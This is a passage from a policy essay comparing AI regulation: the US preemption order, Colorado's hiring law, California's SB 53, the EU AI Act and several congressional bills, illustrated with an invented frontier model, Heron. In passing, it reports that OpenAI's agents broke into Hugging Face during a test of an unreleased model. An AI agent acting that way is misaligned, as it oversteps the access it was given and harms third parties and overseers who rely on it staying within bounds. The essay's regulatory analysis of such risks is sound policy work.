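President Trump took up these complaints in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He objected to fifty different sets of rules, to state laws with effects beyond the state's borders, and to what he called ideological bias in laws such as Colorado's. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and, as far as federal law allowed, to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

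A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws. The bill was to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. The order did not list discrimination among the exemptions, although it left room for others.

In the xAI case, the Justice Department argued that Colorado's law was itself discriminatory. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the department's claim that developers would have to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics". The department reasoned that a company afraid of liability for unequal results would adjust its system until the results were equal. The 2024 law also exempted systems used solely to widen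 the applicant pool in order to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

The worry about forced adjustments is reasonable if a company changes applicants' scores according to their race. It doesn't apply to the dialect case, where the fix is to stop marking people down for how they write. Ely would probably have sided with Colorado on the exemption, because he thought courts had little reason to be suspicious when a white majority disadvantaged its own members. The Supreme Court has since become much stricter about any use of race, so Colorado might have lost on this point.

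Federal law already forbids discrimination in employment, housing and lending, as xAI pointed out in its complaint. Opponents of preemption therefore overstate the danger when they fear that minorities would be unprotected if Congress put nothing in place of the state laws. But nobody can use the federal laws until someone detects the discrimination, and covert bias is hard to detect from a rejection letter. Cases about dialect would also often depend on showing that an apparently neutral system has worse effects on one race, and in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give that kind of case low priority. Without state rules, an applicant would keep most of her legal rights but have less help finding out when a company had violated them.

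### Weighing the two groups

The applicants have a stronger claim to protection than the outside companies. About one in twenty Colorado residents is Black, and neither the hotel's managers nor the developer's directors are likely to lose a job because of how they write. The law's burden on outside companies also falls on businesses in Colorado, which can lobby and complain. The outside companies can also stop selling hiring tools in the state, while an applicant may be unable to find an employer that doesn't use one.

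This does not mean that a court should bring back the 2024 law. Legislators replaced it with broad support from both parties, and on Ely's theory, a group's losing a vote does not necessarily mean that the political process malfunctioned. The process could have been more open, since legislators passed a complicated bill in about a week while a federal lawsuit was pending. But they required the attorney general to consult consumer advocates as well as companies and to hold at least one public hearing on his rules. If the new explanations prove useless against covert bias, applicants' representatives can ask for the impact assessments again next year.

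Outside companies are still entitled to equal treatment, so Colorado shouldn't give local developers easier terms. It should also leave decisions made entirely in other states to those states. If fifty sets of rules become too expensive, the natural place to complain is Congress, where Colorado's applicants and California's companies both have representatives. On a process-based account, what Congress decides after hearing from both should normally stand, even if it decides that existing civil rights laws are enough. The case for an executive order that uses broadband money to pressure Colorado is much weaker on this account, since the people who lose the money may have nothing to do with AI.

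Congress also has a reason to be careful about overriding states altogether. A group that fails to persuade Congress may still persuade Colorado's legislators, and preemption would take away that chance. States have often protected minorities less well than the federal government has, as the history of segregation shows, but federal civil rights laws dealt with this by setting a minimum that states may exceed.

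Congress could do something similar here by requiring any developer that sells a general-purpose model for hiring to test it with paired texts like those Hofmann and colleagues used, and to publish the results. A start-up in Ohio that built its tool on such a model could reuse those results instead of paying for fifty assessments, and the requirement would also protect applicants in states without their own AI law.

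## Laws and bills, from published safety plans to approval before release

Neither of Colorado's laws let the state delay a release. Laws aimed at frontier developers come closer. California makes developers publish a safety plan and follow it, and the European Union can also order changes to a model already on the market. Members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models, and one bill would require government approval before an advanced model is released. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats will control Congress from January, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes this as a new opportunity to regulate. But President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

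An invented model, Heron, makes the designs easier to compare. Its American developer has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI in the past three years, and used 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train the model. In tests, Heron breaks into 30% of simulated hospital networks, while the company's previous model broke into 5%. The company wants to open Heron as a hosted service on 1 March and publish the weights on 1 April. It expects itself and its customers to gain $300 million in the first year whether or not it publishes the weights. It puts the chance of a single attack costing $5 billion at 2% if Heron stays behind the company's filters, and at 10% if the weights are published and anyone can remove the filters. Even with the filters, it expects criminals to carry out 300 extra attacks on hospitals, costing about $5 million each.

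### California: choose a plan and keep to it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law made California the first state to legislate specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 much narrower and "very light-touch".

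*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts its main duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarises those assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if a life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

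Under SB 53, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. The law improves on the White House accord because the state can punish a company that breaks its promises, but the company can change those promises. It must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. Suppose Heron's developer had promised never to publish the weights of a model that breaks into more than 20% of test networks. It could raise the limit on 25 March, publish the weights on 1 April and explain the change on 24 April.

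Heron would therefore be released on both dates. The company would have to report on the risk of a $5 billion attack. The law would not make it consider the 300 smaller ones, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The smaller attacks would cost $1.5 billion altogether, but no single one comes near the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft of June 2026 left out the words "single incident", but the bill that followed in July restored them.

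The same article points out that California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm, such as a death or an injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have had nothing to report under this part of the law.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 might not have helped the researchers OpenAI fired, even if their account of what happened is accurate.

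Under SB 53, a hospital can report an incident to the state, but it cannot sue the developer or demand an answer before a release. It gets information, which it could use to lobby for stronger rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks like those SB 53 requires. Requiring them is probably the easiest form of regulation to agree on because it leaves almost all of the decision to the developer.

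### The European Union: the developer proposes a limit

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk, and Heron's training used thirty times that number. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2026.

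A voluntary code of practice fills in the details of the Act. Independent experts wrote it in 2025 after consulting about a thousand participants, including civil society groups, so outsiders had some influence on the general rules. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it complies.

Under the code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, explains them to the AI Office and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails them. The developer normally gives the office a report on the model by launch day. So Heron's developer could decide that a 2% chance of a $5 billion attack is acceptable, and the office could disagree. In California, by contrast, no official has the job of judging whether the company's limit is good enough.

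The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or with help from outside experts. If the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns, the Commission can ask for better safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are "requests" under the Act, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard and to receive reasons, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

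Heron's developer would not have to wait for the office's opinion, so it would open the hosted service on 1 March. Officials would then have a month to persuade or order the company to keep the weights private. If their evaluation took until May, they could still stop the company from distributing Heron in Europe, but hospitals there would face attackers who already had a copy.

Under the Act, companies that build products on someone else's model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office. A hospital that fears an attack but doesn't build on the model has no such right. It could take its evidence to a panel of independent scientists, who can alert the office to a systemic risk, but the panel doesn't have to act on it.

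### FRONTIER: licensed verifiers and an emergency brake

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would preserve stronger state laws, which the July bill would have overridden. She had not released the revised text by 29 November, so the details here come from the July bill.

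The bill adopts much of SB 53 and adds two kinds of outside check. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The largest, including Heron's developer, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework is adequate, which is the step missing from the accord. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not hide a bad result from the government.

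The bill would write an outcome-based test into law, under which mitigation is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would probably approve the hosted version of Heron, because its $300 million in gains exceeds its catastrophic risk of $100 million (2% of $5 billion). It would object to releasing the open weights, which have the same gains but a catastrophic risk of $500 million. But the bill has the same single-incident rule as SB 53, so the verifier need not count the $1.5 billion in harm from smaller attacks. When that harm is included, even the hosted version does far more harm than good.

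The company could still release the weights if the verifier objected. It would have to describe how it planned to respond, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow the verifier's recommendations. If the verifier thought the danger was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who alone could suspend the release. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

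The wording may give the Secretary more room to act than that criticism suggests. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe need not be close. A 10% chance of catastrophe over the next year could qualify. Congress should settle this in the text, because otherwise a Secretary could read the definition broadly or narrowly depending on whether they like the company.

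The procedure is much better than the one Howard Lutnick used against Fable 5. In a provisional order, the Secretary would have to describe the danger, what would end the restrictions and any fix that would help. The developer would get a warning and a chance to respond first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The developer could then ask for a hearing, see the information behind the order and require the Secretary to prove that the evidence was adequate. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The Secretary would have to publish any final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings.

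However, no court could review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. Fable was offline for 18 days, and under this bill Lutnick could have kept it offline that long without facing a judge. He could also have appointed the hearing officer himself. The bill does bar the president and all other officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official might get around that by giving another reason, such as the concern about foreign military intelligence in Lutnick's letter.

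Almost all these rights belong to the developer. Hospitals could comment on the regulations, because the bill requires ordinary rulemaking, and anyone could report an incident. But officials "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. State attorneys general could sue developers for some violations, but a hospital could not. Verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, so a hospital that lost money could recover nothing from a careless verifier.

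### MONITOR and SAFE: the government goes first

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current review. An important legal difference is that OpenAI could in theory have refused to take part in that review.

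Under MONITOR, the government would have to approve each version of Heron before its release. The regulator would rely on independent verifiers, as in FRONTIER, but a bad assessment would matter more because the company would need approval. American agencies that refuse an application must normally give at least brief reasons, and the applicant can usually challenge the refusal in court. This gives the company some protection, but if it takes eight months to win its case, its model may no longer be at the frontier.

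Licensing could also give outsiders a decision to challenge in court, a benefit its supporters seldom mention. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the drugs that states used for executions. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. A hospital that wanted an emergency order against Heron would probably lose for the same reason. If a regulator had to approve Heron before release, the hospital could challenge the approval, but it would still have to convince a judge that this particular model was likely to injure it, which is hard to do before an attack.

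Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would intervene earliest. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined the proposal in a release dated 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it is still a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

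Schiff wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that independent monitors inside the companies were among the most promising ideas he had heard. The SAFE draft takes this idea further than his own bill, which leaves testing to private organisations.

If the government's standards ruled out a model that breaks into 30% of hospital networks, Heron's own developer could not use it. A rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The draft would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

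The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would have had a good claim under this rule, but the 300 hospitals in the Heron example might not, because a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital is doing what its user intended. In an earlier commentary on a similar blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other duties consequences, but that somebody still has to turn the principle into a workable standard. A large part of that work is deciding whether developers are liable for misuse by customers.

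The bill's worst weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028.

| | Who sets the acceptable risk | What could stop Heron | What a hospital could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Nothing, if it follows its own framework | Report an incident |
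| EU AI Act and code | The developer, but the AI Office can object | An order from the Commission, probably after launch | Send evidence to the scientific panel |
| FRONTIER (July text) | A licensed verifier, using the bill's test | An emergency order | Comment on the rules and report an incident |
| MONITOR | The regulator, with verifiers' help | Lack of approval | Try to challenge an approval in court |
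| SAFE draft | The government | A failed test, even before internal use | Sue over the model's unintended actions |

A bill's thresholds and definitions can matter as much as the powers it grants. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model.

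Representative Pramila Jayapal has gone furthest in giving outsiders a say in the company's own decision. Her framework would require AI companies to hold a public charter, high-risk systems to be approved before release, and boards to include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). One such director could ask about hospitals before the launch, but the other directors could outvote her. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would let people challenge decisions that AI influences, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, but it offers this for decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and credit, and a decision to release a system is not about the hospital it affects.

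### What approval costs

Supporters of prior approval have to justify the delay, which also affects harmless models. A 60-day review of Heron would postpone about $49 million of the $300 million in gains. The delay would be justified if the review led to better filters that prevented even one in twenty of the smaller attacks, which would save $75 million. For a model with no such risks, the review would postpone the gains without preventing any attacks. It would also keep some defenders waiting, as happened with GPT-5.6.

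Delay gets worse if few people are qualified to review. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a pseudonymous opinion piece, compares the verifiers in FRONTIER to bridge inspectors. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage works like a ban. FRONTIER would at least spare start-ups, because it requires verifiers only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

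The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be quicker and more independent than testing by a new private industry. It also warns that a mandatory government review is only as good as the agency's staff and tools. The present testing centre, with its $10 million budget, would either delay every model or approve them all without proper scrutiny.

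Regulators' mistakes are another drawback of requiring approval. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and its tests flag 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones a year, so half of its refusals would be wrong even though the tests are fairly good. Officials also have a reason to err on the side of refusal. They could face a hearing in Congress if a model they approved caused a hospital to lose its records, but they are unlikely to be blamed for delaying a model that would have saved a patient, because nobody could identify that patient.

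Approval could also depend on politics. In August, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) announced a letter from five Democratic senators about the administration's unpredictable treatment of new models and its unclear standards. Four months later Schiff, one of the five, proposed licensing by a new regulator in the Commerce Department, the department that took Fable offline. His bill is consistent with the letter because it would replace secret standards with legal ones, but it would also give the department more power over every developer. An official who wanted to punish a company might only have to delay its licence application, whereas under an emergency power he has to issue an order and defend it.

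### What approval can prevent

The case for prior approval is easiest to make for the weights, because an order issued a month after their publication would protect hardly anyone. Fines and lawsuits don't make up for this, since Heron's developer could not pay for the damage from many $5 billion attacks. Review therefore has to come before release to work, even if the reviewers are sometimes wrong.

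Schiff makes a different argument, that no company can be careful alone. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he blames the profit motive and a collective action problem, in which a developer that spends two extra months on safety loses customers to one that doesn't. A licence makes every competitor wait, so each loses less by being careful. This argument works well for American companies but less well for a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, because an American agency couldn't make that developer wait.

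American drug regulation offers some evidence on how to design such a system. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Under the law at the time, it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was not satisfied with the safety data and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. Congress then required companies to get the FDA's active approval before selling a new drug.

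Kelsey succeeded because she was stubborn, and a less determined reviewer would have let the 60 days run out. An AI licensing law therefore has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. For a hosted model, the release could reasonably go ahead, because officials can still restrict it later. For open weights, it is safer to treat a missed deadline as a refusal, but give the developer a right to a quick decision from a judge so that officials cannot block a release by failing to answer. Heron's hosted service could then open on 1 May after a 60-day review even if officials had reached no conclusion, while its weights would stay private until officials or a judge had given a reasoned answer.
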